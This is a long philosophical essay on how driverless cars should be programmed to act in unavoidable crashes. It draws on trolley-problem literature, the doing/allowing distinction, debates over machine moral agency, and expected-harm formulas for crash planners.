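Foot's tram driver has to choose between killing one man and killing five. Foot thought that when the choice is between injuring one person and injuring many, the only rational course is to injure the one. She considered the matter open to dispute when the choice is between injuring some people and failing to help others.

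Thomson later applied the same reasoning to a car. The philosopher Frances Kamm (2013), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, quotes a 2008 paper in which Thomson imagines a driver whose brakes fail as five people appear in the street ahead. The driver can carry on, steer right and kill one person, or steer left and die. Thomson thinks that a driver who lets go of the wheel kills the five and can't plausibly claim to have let them die.

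A nonconsequentialist who thinks a driverless car is in the same position will treat the choice as one between killings, and will often agree with the consequentialist. In the pavement example, that would mean swerving towards the bystander, with 0.7 expected deaths, unless something else protects the bystander. Foot allowed for such a protection when she added that it may matter whether the victim is uninvolved in the threatened disaster.

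Thomson's passer-by at the switch would kill nobody by doing nothing. The physical difference between the passer-by and the trolley's driver is small, though. Thomson observed in 1985 that the driver could drive the trolley into the five by "just sitting there, doing nothing". Thomson still believed that the driver would kill them, but found it hard to say exactly why. It is at least as hard to say why a car that stays on its planned path would kill the people it hits.

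In 1985 Thomson held that the passer-by may turn the trolley but doesn't have to. She thought that turning it is permissible but probably wrongs the man on the side track, because the passer-by gives up the man's life for the five without his consent. By 2008 she no longer thought it permissible. Shaver explains in *Thomson's Trolley Switch* (2011) that this removes the need to solve the trolley problem, because there is no longer a permissible killing to contrast with pushing the man off the footbridge. If a car is like the passer-by and Thomson's later view is right, the two sides disagree even about turning onto the side road.

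Kamm rejects Thomson's reason for the change, and thinks that we may sometimes make others bear a loss that we would refuse to bear ourselves. Suppose six people are drowning and I have a life preserver that could save either five of them or the sixth. If I needed it to stay alive, I could keep it. If I don't need it, I may give it to the five, even though the sixth person then dies without having agreed to it. Thomson could answer that this is a case of letting someone die, and Kamm accepts that killing is different. But then Thomson's conclusion has to rest on the difference between killing and letting die, and the point about bearing the loss oneself adds little.

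### How the car saves the five

Kamm thinks who turns the trolley usually matters less than how the turn saves people. The barrier case adapts Kamm's example of a driver who can press a button that topples a fat man from a bridge into the trolley's path. The driver would kill one person instead of five, so Foot's reasoning seems to allow pressing the button, but Kamm finds it as wrong as cutting up a healthy patient. Kamm also thinks the driver may not stop the trolley with a bomb if a piece of the bomb will kill someone nearby.

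The person near the bomb dies only as a side effect, so an objection to using people doesn't explain that verdict. Foot had already described a similar case. A hospital can save five patients by making a gas, but the process will release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient whom nobody can move. The sixth patient's death does nothing to save the five, and making the gas still seems wrong.

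Kamm's explanation depends on how the harm is connected to the rescue. When a trolley turns away from five people and nothing else threatens them, its moving away is their becoming safe, rather than a cause of it in the way that a medicine causes a recovery. Anyone the trolley then hits dies as a result of the rescue itself. By contrast, a bomb that moves the trolley also kills a person nearby. The rescue consists in the trolley's moving away, not in the explosion, so the explosion is a mere means to saving the five.

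Roughly, Kamm's Principle of Permissible Harm permits an agent to save a larger number of people when their being saved, or an event that amounts to their being saved, harms a smaller number. It forbids doing so when a mere means to the rescue directly harms the smaller number, or when the harm is itself such a means.

The principle also covers some cases in which nobody redirects a threat. Suppose the five are sitting on a turntable. We can swing them out of the trolley's way, but their weight in the new position will start a rock slide that kills someone else. Kamm thinks we may turn the table, even though the rocks never threatened the five.

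Kamm's principle distinguishes two crashes that someone who only counts deaths would treat alike. When a car turns away from five people into a side road, the turn itself saves them. In Della Foresta's motorway case, car B drives off the road so that car A can take its lane. This kills car B's occupant and is only a means of making room for car A, so the principle seems to forbid it unless the occupant agrees.

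Kamm thinks the principle is too strict in its rough form. Suppose a tractor is also heading for the five, and the trolley, as it turns away, will press a switch that stops the tractor. The trolley's turning away does not by itself make the five safe, but Kamm still thinks we may turn it.

Kamm also holds that the person on the other track may resist, even by sending the trolley back. On this view, two cars that can exchange messages could each be entitled to push the same danger towards the other, so a designer who accepted it would need a further rule to prevent that.

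Kamm's principle seems to allow the car to turn onto the pavement as well as into the side road, because the people in its lane become safe when it turns away from them, wherever it goes next. A nonconsequentialist who wants to treat the two turns differently needs another reason.

Lawlor (2021), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, describes a case called Follow the Leader. Seven adults are waiting to cross a British road, where cars drive on the left. One runs and gets clear of the approaching car's lane. Five follow too late and are still in the lane when the car arrives. The seventh has stayed on the pavement. The car can hit the five, swerve right and hit the first runner, or swerve left and hit the person on the pavement. If only the number of deaths mattered, swerving left would be no worse than swerving right, but to most people it looks much worse. Lawlor contrasts this with a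 trolley that could turn onto either of two side tracks, each with one person on it, where there is no obvious reason to prefer either track.

For Lawlor, the difference is that pavements, pedestrian crossings and traffic islands should remain safe spaces even when a car could save more lives by entering them. Thomson's 1985 paper contains a similar case, in which a mayor has put picnic tables on a disused track and guaranteed convalescents from the hospital that no trolley will ever come that way. A trolley then threatens five workmen, and the mayor is standing at the switch. Thomson thought it plain that the mayor may not turn the trolley onto a convalescent, and was surprised that some people disagreed. A road authority that builds a pavement arguably makes pedestrians a similar promise. Hübner and White (2018), in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, instead distinguish between involved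 and uninvolved people, which would also protect the bystander in the pavement example.

### Passengers, small harms and fault

A consequentialist who adds up harm counts the passenger as one more person who might die. Nonconsequentialists can take several views of the passenger. In the 2008 paper, Thomson held that a driver who would otherwise kill five people must steer to his own death if he can. A passenger in a driverless car isn't driving, so it isn't obvious that he has this duty. But the passenger, unlike the pedestrians, chose to travel in the machine that now endangers others.

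Justice Everywhere's *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?* describes a trolley taking an injured passenger to hospital when someone is trapped on the track ahead. If the driver stops, the passenger will die of their injuries. The driver clearly has to stop, apparently because driving on would harm the person on the track, while stopping only fails to save the passenger from injuries they already have. A self-driving car that hit a wall would kill a healthy passenger, so someone could agree that the trolley driver must stop and still think that the car should not hit the wall.

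Public opinion doesn't help much here. *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (Nyholm, 2023) describes surveys in which people wanted other people's cars to minimise overall harm, but wanted their own car always to save its passengers. Manufacturers have reason to care about these preferences, but they are weak evidence about what is right, because people's answers changed with whose life was at stake.

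The tanker case tests whether small harms can add up to a large one. Suppose a designer scores a death as 1 and a day with a sore throat as 0.001. The 2,000 sore throats then total 2, so the car should turn and kill the one person. If the fumes reached only 900 people, the total would be 0.9, so the car should hit the tanker. A consequentialist who finds it absurd to kill someone to prevent sore throats can refuse to add the two kinds of harm together, or give much more weight to whoever would be worst off.

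Since Foot's article appeared, nonconsequentialists have disagreed about whether we must save the greater number. Foot imagined a doctor with a scarce drug, one patient who needs all of it, and five who need a fifth each. She thought that we must save the five. Elizabeth Anscombe, another Oxford philosopher, replied in the same issue that giving the drug to the one would not be wrong. None of the five could complain of being wronged, she argued, because the drug went to someone who needed it and was not wasted. Anscombe accepted that their greater number was a good reason to help them, but not that the doctor had to act on it.

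Anscombe was writing about whom to help, and someone could agree with her about that while agreeing with Foot about whom to injure. If we apply her method to the tanker, we consider people's complaints one at a time. Nobody near the tanker has a complaint worse than a sore throat, so no number of sore throats can outweigh a death. But in the side road case, none of the five has a stronger complaint than the one person. Thomson thought the philosopher John Taurek, who doubted that numbers should count, might tell the trolley driver to flip a coin. A nonconsequentialist who wants the car to turn for five lives, but not for 2,000 sore throats, has to explain which harms add up, including whether broken legs do.

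Fault can also change a nonconsequentialist's verdict. Thomson allowed that it might be better for the trolley to hit the five if they were gangsters who had tied the one man to the other track. Lawlor's five runners are only careless. They follow a first runner who judged the gap correctly and would have been fine if nobody had followed. Lawlor still thinks the car should not swerve into the first runner to save the five. If cars swerve to save the greater number, the five effectively get the first runner killed.

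Some nonconsequentialists would go further and say that people who create a danger become liable to bear the harm. Lawlor finds the appeal to responsibility plausible but doesn't build a rule on it, because a car can rarely determine who is at fault in a crash. In another of Lawlor's cases, a freak wind blows two pedestrians into the road while a third just manages to stay on the pavement. The two in the road have done nothing wrong, but Lawlor would still have the car stay off the pavement.

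Under the resulting rule, a car should stay in its lane and brake unless it can swerve without putting anyone else at risk. In the pavement example, the car would take option A, which has the most expected deaths of the three. A consequentialist who supported the rule would abandon it if it led to more deaths overall, whereas Lawlor would keep people on the pavement safe even if somewhat more people died.

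### Whether verdicts on cases are evidence

Most of these nonconsequentialist arguments rely on people's intuitions about cases. The philosopher Peter Königs thinks this is a poor basis for programming cars. He treats the trolley problem as a paradox. Most people think we may turn the trolley but may not push the man off the footbridge. Yet the two cases don't seem to differ in any way that should matter, and if they don't, we should judge them the same way. At least one of these beliefs must be false.

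Many philosophers have hoped to find a principle that explains people's verdicts and is also plausible in its own right. Königs doubts that one exists. Philosophers have been looking since the 1960s without agreeing on one, and some of the verdicts look arbitrary. Joshua Greene, a psychologist, found that most people object to pushing the man off the footbridge, but most accept dropping him onto the track through a trapdoor that opens with a switch. It's hard to see how that difference could matter morally.

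Königs argues that if people's reactions to trolley cases are this erratic, their reactions to car crashes, which are similar but more complicated, are likely to be erratic too. Königs concludes that designers should give little weight to verdicts on particular crashes and start from more general judgements, such as that killing fewer people is more acceptable than killing more, that car users must not shift risk onto pedestrians and cyclists, and that it is worse to kill someone who is taking no part in the traffic than someone who is. So Königs doubts that designers can learn much about right and wrong from the Moral Machine experiment, which asked millions of people around the world whom a driverless car should hit.

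Königs argues that even if we learned our general judgements from cases, we learned them from cases of every kind, and trolleys and car crashes make up a tiny fraction of those.

Keeling uses the example of the surgeon to defend relying on verdicts about cases. If avoiding harm were all that mattered, the surgeon would have to kill one patient to save five. If we are confident that the surgeon must not do this, we know that something besides the amount of harm matters, even if we don't yet know what. Lawlor similarly compares trolley cases to laboratory experiments.

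Keeling answers the objection that real crashes involve risk by arguing that a designer has to know what makes an outcome good or bad before multiplying its value by a probability, and that hypothetical cases help with the first step. Keeling concedes that philosophers should not turn their verdicts on these cases directly into crash algorithms, because the car may be unable to detect how many people are in front of it, let alone estimate each person's chance of survival. Keeling thinks it is better to use the verdicts to give engineers, philosophers and other interested parties a list of things to consider when they design the car. Woollard, in *The New Trolley Problem*, finds this convincing but doubts that the distinction between doing and allowing harm applies to cars in the same way as it does to people.

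Königs could reply that thought experiments are only as reliable as the intuitions they depend on, and that the trapdoor result suggests those intuitions are unreliable. This is a serious problem for Kamm's finer distinctions. Kamm gave the driver a button to show that toppling the man is wrong even without a personal push, yet most people accept the trapdoor, which also needs no push. The surgeon case is much safer evidence because nearly everyone gives the same answer, and that answer is supported by the widely held judgement that doctors may not kill patients for their organs. I would not want an engineer to rely on people's reactions to bridges and turntables as grounds for writing the Principle of Permissible Harm into a car's planner, but it seems reasonable to reject a theory that permits the surgeon to kill the patient.

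General judgements also conflict with one another. In the pavement example, the preference for fewer deaths favours the pavement, at 0.7. The judgement about people who take no part in traffic excludes the pavement, and the one about shifting risk onto pedestrians favours the wall, at 0.9. Königs accepts that such principles hold only other things being equal and take skill to apply. A designer still has to decide how many lives the bystander's protection is worth. An obvious way to start is to ask whether the car should still keep off the pavement if there were thirty pedestrians in the lane instead of three.

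## Whether the moral rules for a human driver apply to a machine

Foot, Thomson and Kamm asked what people may do. An engineer can use their answers only if a car should follow the same rules as a person, and many writers assume that it should. A post on the blog of the Uehiro Centre, an ethics institute at Oxford, considers a driver who can save a child in the road only by swerving, which would kill the driver. Few people would call swerving wrong, so a driver who wants to avoid doing wrong has a reason to swerve. The post then applies the argument to the people who design and use driverless cars.

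Francis and Karhu (2023), in *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, call this assumption the Reduction to Acts Thesis. It holds that we may program a machine to perform a type of act in a given situation if and only if an impartial human would be permitted to perform that type of act. Two acts belong to the same type if they have the same morally relevant effects. If the thesis is true, designers only need to work out what an impartial stranger at the wheel should do and program the machine to do it.

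Francis and Karhu reject the thesis that we should program machines to do whatever a human ought to do. It seems to follow from two claims, that we should program machines to do what they ought to do, and that they ought to do whatever a human ought to do. But Francis and Karhu argue that the machines we can build today have no moral duties. Thomson pointed out that a toaster ought, in a sense, to toast bread, since one that doesn't is defective. In that sense, an autonomous weapon ought to fire whenever an authorised soldier orders it to, even at an innocent civilian, though the soldier ought not to give that order.

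### Deciding in advance

Someone who programs a car to brake for pedestrians gives it a disposition, a standing tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances, rather than making it brake on a particular occasion. The car may find several pedestrians in its path, or none. Other people can learn of a disposition and change their behaviour because of it. The philosopher Derek Parfit had already discussed the human version, in which people whose dispositions are visible to others do better for themselves if they are disposed to act against their own interests.

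Francis and Karhu imagine a future police department that replaces its hostage negotiators with robots. The robots respond to every kidnapping with immediate lethal force, killing hostages and kidnappers alike, and the department publicizes this policy. If the policy deters every would-be kidnapper, nobody dies, so it may well be permissible to program the robots this way. But it seems wrong for a human operator to order such an attack during an actual kidnapping. Similarly, nobody may destroy the world in revenge for a nuclear attack. Yet if rival states were certain to behave rationally and nothing could go wrong, it might be permissible to build a machine that would do so.

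Both examples depend on almost perfect deterrence. Suppose human negotiators lose ten people a year and each robot attack would kill five. The robots then save lives only if fewer than two kidnappings a year still happen. Crash programs probably deter much less, because a pedestrian running for a bus is not thinking about how cars are programmed. But they may affect some people's behaviour, such as the person in the Uehiro Centre's post who deliberately steps in front of a car to make it swerve. A driver who swerves into a wall to spare a stranger may be acting admirably, but if a fleet of cars were publicly known to do this, malicious people would have an easy way to kill passengers. Francis and Karhu accept that it can also be wrong to program a machine to do what a human would be permitted to do.

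A consequentialist can accept all of this, because people's reactions to a program are among the consequences of writing it. So this argument counts against the Reduction to Acts Thesis without favouring either kind of theory.

### Not knowing who will be harmed

The other argument in *Getting machines to do your dirty work* is for people who accept common-sense constraints on killing, and it relies on what programmers don't know. Three unconscious patients, Ali, Bianca and Annabelle, have blood types A, B and AB. They all have a disease that will soon reach the same stage in each of them, and that stage is equally likely to be A, B or AB. Without treatment, patients survive only if the stage matches their blood type. A medical robot can give all three or none of them a drug that reverses who lives and who dies.

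| Stage of the disease | Who dies without the drug | Who dies with the drug |
|---|---|---|
| A | Bianca and Annabelle | Ali |
| B | Ali and Annabelle | Bianca |
| AB | Ali and Bianca | Annabelle |

Suppose a doctor is directing the robot and knows that the disease has reached the A stage. Giving the drug would kill Ali, who would otherwise live, and save the other two. Most people balk at this, including many who would divert a runaway train from five people towards one. If the doctor doesn't know the stage, the drug lowers each patient's risk of death from 2/3 to 1/3, and giving it seems permissible.

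Programmers who have to decide before the disease progresses know as little as the second doctor, so it seems they may program the robot to give the drug. But by the time the robot acts, the stage of the disease will be known, and the robot will do what a human would then be forbidden to do.

One objection is that the programmers know that if they had all the facts, they would refuse to kill the one patient who would have survived, whatever the stage turned out to be. The philosophers Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve hold that if we know we would rank two options the same way whatever the facts turned out to be, we should rank them that way now.

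Francis and Karhu reply with an example about aspirin. Delivering millions of painkillers for minor headaches adds traffic, which is bound to kill a few people. Anyone who thinks that preventing one death matters more than preventing any number of headaches would call off the deliveries if they knew who was going to die. Yet hardly anyone thinks we should stop delivering aspirin. People with common-sense views about death and headaches therefore have a reason to doubt the principle. Utilitarians can keep it, because they don't think it would be wrong to kill Ali.

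Another, more direct argument for giving the drug imagines three separate drugs in its place, each of which affects only one patient. Ali's drug halves Ali's risk of death, so the doctor should give it, just as a surgeon should perform a risky operation on an unconscious cancer patient if it improves the patient's chances by that much. The same is true of Bianca's drug and Annabelle's, whether or not the others have had theirs. Giving all three has the same effect as giving the original drug.

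The philosopher Johann Frick thinks this kind of reasoning permits too much. Frick argues that we may adopt a procedure only if we can justify every stage to each person when that stage occurs, even if a machine carries it out. Frick imagines a hundred children with paraplegia and an automatic process that would choose ten of them by a fair lottery, kill them in medical experiments and use the results to cure the other ninety. Even if the gamble were in every child's interest beforehand, Frick thinks it would be wrong to start the process, because nobody could justify the experiments to the ten children once the lottery had picked them.

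Francis and Karhu agree that starting it may be wrong but reject Frick's explanation. They change the case so that a button kills ten random children at once, and doctors then study their bodies. None of the children had objected to such study. No later stage imposes anything on a living child, yet pressing the button seems just as bad. They suggest instead that killing children in order to use their bodies is especially wrong.

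This reply limits their argument, however. If using people in this way is wrong even when nobody knows who the victims will be, the programmers' ignorance does not remove every constraint. They claim only that a program has some justification if it is in everyone's interest beforehand. They also mention a case from Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill, in which a community fits its ambulances with a braking system that will not stop for a pedestrian if stopping would kill a greater number of patients on board. Most people would think it wrong to install the system.

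The argument faces a further difficulty if the robot's owner can stop it at the last moment. If it would be wrong to kill Ali knowingly, the owner should apparently program the robot to give the drug and then prevent it from doing so, which is absurd. One answer is to apply the argument only to machines that nobody can stop in time, which usually include a car that will crash within two seconds.

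The argument is harder to apply to the pavement example. The car's designers don't know the names of the five people, but they know where each one will be. If everyone were equally likely to be any of the five, each person's risk of death would be 24% if the car braked, 18% if it hit the wall and 14% if it swerved onto the pavement. Swerving would then be in everyone's interest. But someone who walks everywhere and never rides in a car cannot be the passenger. If that person is equally likely to be any of the four people on foot, their risk is 17.5% if the car swerves and zero if it hits the wall. Everyone would prefer swerving only if they didn't know how they themselves travel.

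### Whether a constraint can bind a machine

Brian Talbot, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves make a different argument in their 2017 chapter *When Robots Should Do the Wrong Thing*. As Woollard describes it, they place harmful events on a continuum from people's intentional acts to natural disasters, and they put autonomous machines closer to the disasters. They argue that agency requires intentional action, which means acting for a reason. Acting for a reason requires attitudes such as belief and desire, and these require phenomenal consciousness, meaning that there is something it is like to have them. They think machines lack consciousness, at least for the near future, and so are not agents.

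Moral constraints apply only to agents. An earthquake can have terrible consequences without breaking a promise or violating a right. If robots are not agents either, we can judge what they do only by its results, and the best world is one in which they always produce the best results they can. On this view, a robot that pushed a man off the footbridge to save five people would not be breaking any duty.

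The people who build the robot are agents, though, and Talbot and colleagues do not conclude that building it is permissible. If a machine is going to kill a woman called Agatha, they find it hard to see how designing and deploying it could be less wrong than killing her directly, since the programmer's intentional action leads so clearly to her death. *Robot Ethics 2.0*, a review in The Philosophers' Magazine of the book that contains the chapter, reports their conclusions that a robot ethics ought to be consequentialist and that this does not make it permissible for humans to create such robots. So a nonconsequentialist can accept the whole argument about robots and still object to what the designer does.

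Talbot and colleagues then argue that some kinds of uncertainty could make it permissible to build a consequentialist robot even if deontology is true. Francis and Karhu explain one version of the argument. Suppose that as probabilities fall, the constraint against imposing a harm weakens faster than our reasons to provide a benefit. It could then be wrong to kill one person to cure a billion headaches, but permissible to impose a 0.01% risk of death for a 0.01% chance of curing them. Since a driverless car will very rarely have to choose between respecting rights and producing the best result, its designers could perhaps ignore constraints.

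This might work for one car. But if a company sells 100,000 cars and each has a 0.01% chance of meeting such a situation, it should expect about ten such situations. The chance of having none is 0.9999^100,000, or roughly 0.0045%, so the company knows, for practical purposes, that its program will violate someone's rights. Francis and Karhu also find it surprising that reasons against harming people should depend on probability so differently from reasons to benefit them.

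Other philosophers doubt that agency requires consciousness. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) argues that a person can believe that Switzerland is a country, and pack a passport for a trip to Zurich because of it, although holding that belief doesn't feel like anything. Semler argues that someone can also want a marker to write on a whiteboard without any feeling of wanting, and that moral concepts and moral understanding don't require consciousness either. Christian List compares machines with companies, which can be morally responsible without feeling anything, and thinks it is feasible to build a driverless car that is a morally responsible agent. The comparison is imperfect because companies have conscious members.

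If Semler or List is right, a future car could have duties of its own, and constraints would apply to it much as they apply to us. That possibility doesn't show that any car on the road today is a moral agent. A planner that minimises a cost function responds to numbers set by people or by training, which is far from recognising a reason not to kill someone. However, a machine that drove better or made better moral arguments wouldn't refute Talbot and colleagues, because their argument depends on consciousness rather than skill.

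Creating a machine that is a moral agent would also raise new problems. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, argue that programming AI to make moral decisions reliably will be difficult whether or not it is conscious. A machine without consciousness may lack capacities such as empathy, while a more humanlike one may have moral standing, which makes it questionable to create it to do our bidding. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, adds that even a competent moral agent should not fill every role a human can. An agent that isn't conscious can't be wronged and doesn't feel emotions, which matters for relationships and some kinds of responsibility.

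### The hospital car

Woollard thinks that people need protection from being harmed by driverless cars even if the cars are not agents. In her main example, a driverless car is taking an injured passenger to hospital along a road too narrow for it to swerve. It must either stop for a trapped pedestrian and let the passenger die, or carry on and crush the pedestrian. She notes on Justice Everywhere that this is a version of a case Kamm discussed, in which the vehicle was a trolley.

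Someone who only counted deaths would have no preference between the car stopping and carrying on, because one person dies either way. If the car had two dying passengers on board, that person would want it to carry on. Woollard calls an ethics that let the car run over the pedestrian "utterly implausible". She thinks that the car, like the trolley's driver, must stop because carrying on would do harm, whereas stopping would only allow it.

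Her account of that distinction starts with a man called Bob, who has been bitten by a poisonous snake. A boulder blocks the road to the hospital, and Bob can get past only by pushing it down a slope, where it will crush Victor, who is trapped there. In a second version, the boulder is already rolling towards Victor, and Bob could stop it by driving into its path, but then he would not reach the hospital in time. Most people think that Bob may not push the boulder but may drive on, even though both men's lives are at stake in each version. When Bob pushes the boulder, a chain of positive facts connects his action to Victor's death: he pushes it, it rolls, and it hits Victor. When he drives on, the only connection is that his car is not in the boulder's way.

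Woollard calls what Bob does to Victor in the first version causal imposition, in which one person's behaviour substantially affects what belongs to someone else, against that person's wishes. Being required to rescue people involves a different kind, which she calls normative imposition, in which someone's body or belongings are put at the use of others. She argues that nothing really belongs to us unless we have some protection against both. A laptop is hardly yours if anyone may use it whenever they like, or if you have to type out strangers' work on it whenever that would help them more than it would burden you.

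The trapped pedestrian's body belongs to the pedestrian, whether a person or a machine is driving the car. It is less clear whether a driverless car can infringe the pedestrian's rights over that body, because such rights are normally held against other people and not against things such as lightning.

We already treat people as doing harm through objects. If a car skids towards a pedestrian and the driver is too frightened to steer, the driver does harm without moving, because we treat the car as an extension of the driver's body. The philosopher Warren Quinn thought such cases depend on the person controlling the object and intending it to do what it does. Woollard disagrees because the frightened driver does harm without intending anything, and someone who could easily stop a log from rolling into an enemy, but chooses not to, only allows the harm.

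Nobody has quite the same relation to a driverless car as a driver has to an ordinary one. Woollard concludes that our existing concepts may not settle who, if anyone, does harm when a driverless car hits someone. We may need a convention that the owner or the programmer counts as doing what the car does, or we may decide to treat the car itself as if it were an agent. She doesn't think either choice would make the constraint against doing harm any less real, because the rule that drivers do what their cars do may itself be partly a convention. Nyholm suggests that if people can adjust a machine's settings and switch it off, it is acting under their supervision and they can be responsible for it. This would help only with cars whose manufacturers give people that control.

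A sceptic could object that if the constraint depends on convention, a society could decide that driverless cars never count as doing harm. Woollard rejects that option because of the hospital car. People may have some freedom to decide how the pedestrian's protection works, but not to remove it.

### Protecting victims and excusing agents

Philosophers who think that doing harm is worse than allowing it defend this view in different ways. Foot and Quinn start from the victim and argue that rights against interference are stronger than rights to aid. Samuel Scheffler starts from the agent and argues that people need the distinction to understand themselves as agents subject to norms. Woollard draws on both approaches, arguing that the distinction protects victims from causal imposition and agents from normative imposition.

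If a machine replaces the driver, moral reasons based on the victim mostly still apply, because the victim is still a person, but reasons based on the agent mostly do not. Keeling thinks it would be too demanding to require a driverless car to hit the skidding motorcyclist to save the crowd. Woollard asks whom this would burden if the car were empty. The car's body does not belong to it as ours belong to us. Its programmers have to write some response anyway, and writing an instruction to accelerate is in principle no more demanding for them than writing one to brake. She leaves open whether killing the motorcyclist would be permissible. But if an empty car could save a crowd by blocking a runaway lorry, the law could reasonably require it to, even though we would not require a human driver to die that way.

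A passenger changes the case again, because the car would carry them into danger without anyone asking them to act. Woollard argues that a driver's permission not to make a sacrifice becomes, for a passenger, protection against a certain kind of harm. In the pavement example, hitting the wall is therefore something the car does to the passenger rather than a sacrifice the passenger makes, and a nonconsequentialist has to justify it to the passenger as well.

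Whether a robot may push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley also depends on why pushing him is wrong. If it is wrong only because of what the pusher intends, and robots have no intentions, it might be permissible for a robot to push him. We could then avoid the constraint against pushing people by stationing robots on bridges. This is hard to believe, which suggests that the man himself has a claim against being used to stop the trolley.

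Autonomous weapons raise the same problem. A pilot who bombs a weapons factory, knowing that some civilians nearby will die, seems to act differently from one who bombs civilians to spread terror. If an autonomous weapon destroyed the factory and killed the civilians, investigators might be unable to tell whether its objective was to destroy the factory or to kill the civilians, or whether it had malfunctioned. They could apply a rule that refers only to the victims, such as "never kill civilians", without knowing this.

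Some arguments about weapons imply that machines should follow stricter rules than people. We partly excuse some soldiers who kill innocent people, because they acted under duress or could not have known better. These excuses don't apply to a weapon, so nobody should program it to do what we would merely excuse in a soldier. That conclusion is right, but it doesn't refute the Reduction to Acts Thesis, since an excused killing is still impermissible. A related argument about cars is that drivers may give some priority to their own lives, whereas a state that regulates cars must treat all its citizens equally. This doesn't refute the thesis either, because the thesis compares the machine with an impartial human.

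Machines cannot care about getting these decisions right, and nobody may be to blame when they get them wrong. These are real drawbacks, and some also argue that we therefore shouldn't let machines make such decisions at all. But suppose human drivers would kill a hundred people in a town over some period, and driverless cars would kill sixty. It would be strange to choose the extra forty deaths so that there was somebody to blame, particularly since a manufacturer or the state could compensate victims without being at fault.

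### What happens to the disagreement

If the Reduction to Acts Thesis is true, the disagreement between consequentialists and nonconsequentialists does not change. Each side will think the car should do what it thinks a human driver should do in the pavement example.

If Talbot and colleagues are right about machines, the car breaks no constraint by swerving into the bystander, and the disagreement shifts from the car to its designer. A designer who programs cars to "minimise expected deaths" knows that some car in a large fleet will probably swerve into a bystander, and a nonconsequentialist can object to the designer's decision for much the same reasons as to a driver's.

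Francis and Karhu's arguments narrow the disagreement in some cases. A nonconsequentialist who would not kill Ali can still program the robot to give the drug, as someone who counts deaths would. This depends on the program lowering everyone's risk. In the pavement example it doesn't, because a person who never rides in a car would be worse off under a rule that sends the car onto the pavement rather than into the wall. Francis and Karhu tentatively suggest replacing the Reduction to Acts Thesis with a thesis about dispositions, on which we may give a machine a disposition if and only if an impartial human facing the same pattern of situations would be permitted to acquire it. They are unsure about this too, because becoming disposed to act wrongly might be bad for a person in a way that it isn't for a machine.

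On Woollard's account, most of the disagreement remains, but it is about different things. If we treat a driverless car like an ordinary one, it is in the position of Foot's driver and does harm under all three options. A nonconsequentialist who wants to protect the bystander therefore still needs a reason other than the distinction between doing and allowing harm. If the car were empty, hitting the wall would kill nobody, and consequentialists and nonconsequentialists could agree that it should do so.

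## Giving the machine a consequentialist rule

A designer who cares only about results can write the car's rule as a formula. For each option a, the car works out

H(a) = p₁(a)h₁(a) + p₂(a)h₂(a) + … + pₙ(a)hₙ(a)

where pᵢ(a) is the probability that option a harms person i, and hᵢ(a) is the size of that harm. The car then takes the option with the smallest total. In the pavement example every harm is a death and counts as 1, so H(a) is the expected number of deaths, and the car swerves onto the pavement, at 0.7.

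*Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (Goodall, 2014) applies a similar formula to a car on a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The car can drive off the bridge, hit the bus head-on, or try to squeeze past. Squeezing past avoids a crash if the bus corrects its course, but otherwise causes a crash worse than the head-on one. Suppose a designer scores the severity of no crash at 0, the head-on crash at 0.5, and the failed squeeze at 0.8. Squeezing past then has a lower expected severity than hitting the bus head-on only if the bus has more than a 37.5% chance of correcting its course. Goodall thinks estimating the outcomes and their chances is the hardest part technically, and scoring their severity is the hardest part morally.

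### Why a designer might choose it

The formula is impartial, so a death adds the same amount whether the victim owns the car or was walking past it. Goodall worries that manufacturers have a reason to favour their customers and could hide that preference in a neural network, where it might show up only in long-term crash statistics. An inspector who could read the formula would immediately see any extra weight given to passengers.

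Like other complete rules, it also never leaves the car without an answer.

A planner already estimates much of what the formula needs. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe working software that generates many possible paths for the car and predicts where other road users will go. For each path and each road user, it multiplies the probability of a collision by the estimated harm. They think minimising total risk alone could put a few people at very high risk, so their planner combines it with other principles.

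In an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, Oesterheld offers a more philosophical defence, arguing that victims do not care about the state of mind of whatever harms them. We don't ask whether a thunderstorm had good intentions, and Oesterheld thinks we should judge a powerful machine the same way. This is an objection to theories that locate the wrong in the agent's intentions. It is weaker against Woollard's view, which starts from the victim's claims.

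Oesterheld also doubts that anyone can state nonconsequentialist distinctions, such as the one between direct and indirect consequences, precisely enough for a machine. Lindner and colleagues' computer tests for the doctrine of double effect are some evidence that people can, at least when a designer has already described the actions and their effects.

### Choosing what to count

A designer who has chosen consequentialism still has to decide what h measures. It could measure the number of deaths, but perhaps the car should count the years of life that people lose. According to an argument in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who die in accidents would all have died eventually, so a crash brings deaths forward rather than adding to their number.

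Suppose the bystander has 60 years left, the passenger 15, and each pedestrian 40.

| Option | Expected deaths | Expected years of life lost |
|---|---|---|
| A: brake in lane | 1.2 | 3 × 0.4 × 40 = 48 |
| B: swerve onto the pavement | 0.7 | 0.7 × 60 = 42 |
| C: swerve into a wall | 0.9 | 0.9 × 15 = 13.5 |

The car now hits the wall, and by a wide margin. The two designers could agree about every probability and both be consequentialists.

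Years of life may not be the right measure either, because by that measure a long miserable life is as good as a long happy one. Traditional consequentialists count happiness, which the car would have to estimate for five strangers. Other consequentialists require only a good enough option, rather than the best one. If "good enough" means less than one expected death, the car may choose either the pavement or the wall.

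*Which consequentialism?* (Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton, 2009) calls these open choices the "free variables" of consequentialism. LessWrong's *Moral divergence*, which summarizes the paper, lists several. Utilitarians who count pleasure and pain disagree about how much each experience is worth. Those who count preferences disagree about what a preference is, and whether it must actually come true or the person must only feel that it has. Both groups need a way to compare different people's good and combine it, for example as a sum or an average.

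Shulman and colleagues think the differences between consequentialist theories matter for a machine, even though consequentialists of different kinds mostly recommend similar actions. They argue that people's moral decisions come largely from unconscious intuitions, and that the principles people give are mostly rationalisations. Two people with different theories may therefore agree because they share intuitions that neither theory contains. A person who believed in counting years of life might still hesitate to drive a passenger into a wall for being old, but a car with only that formula would lack the intuition that makes the person hesitate.

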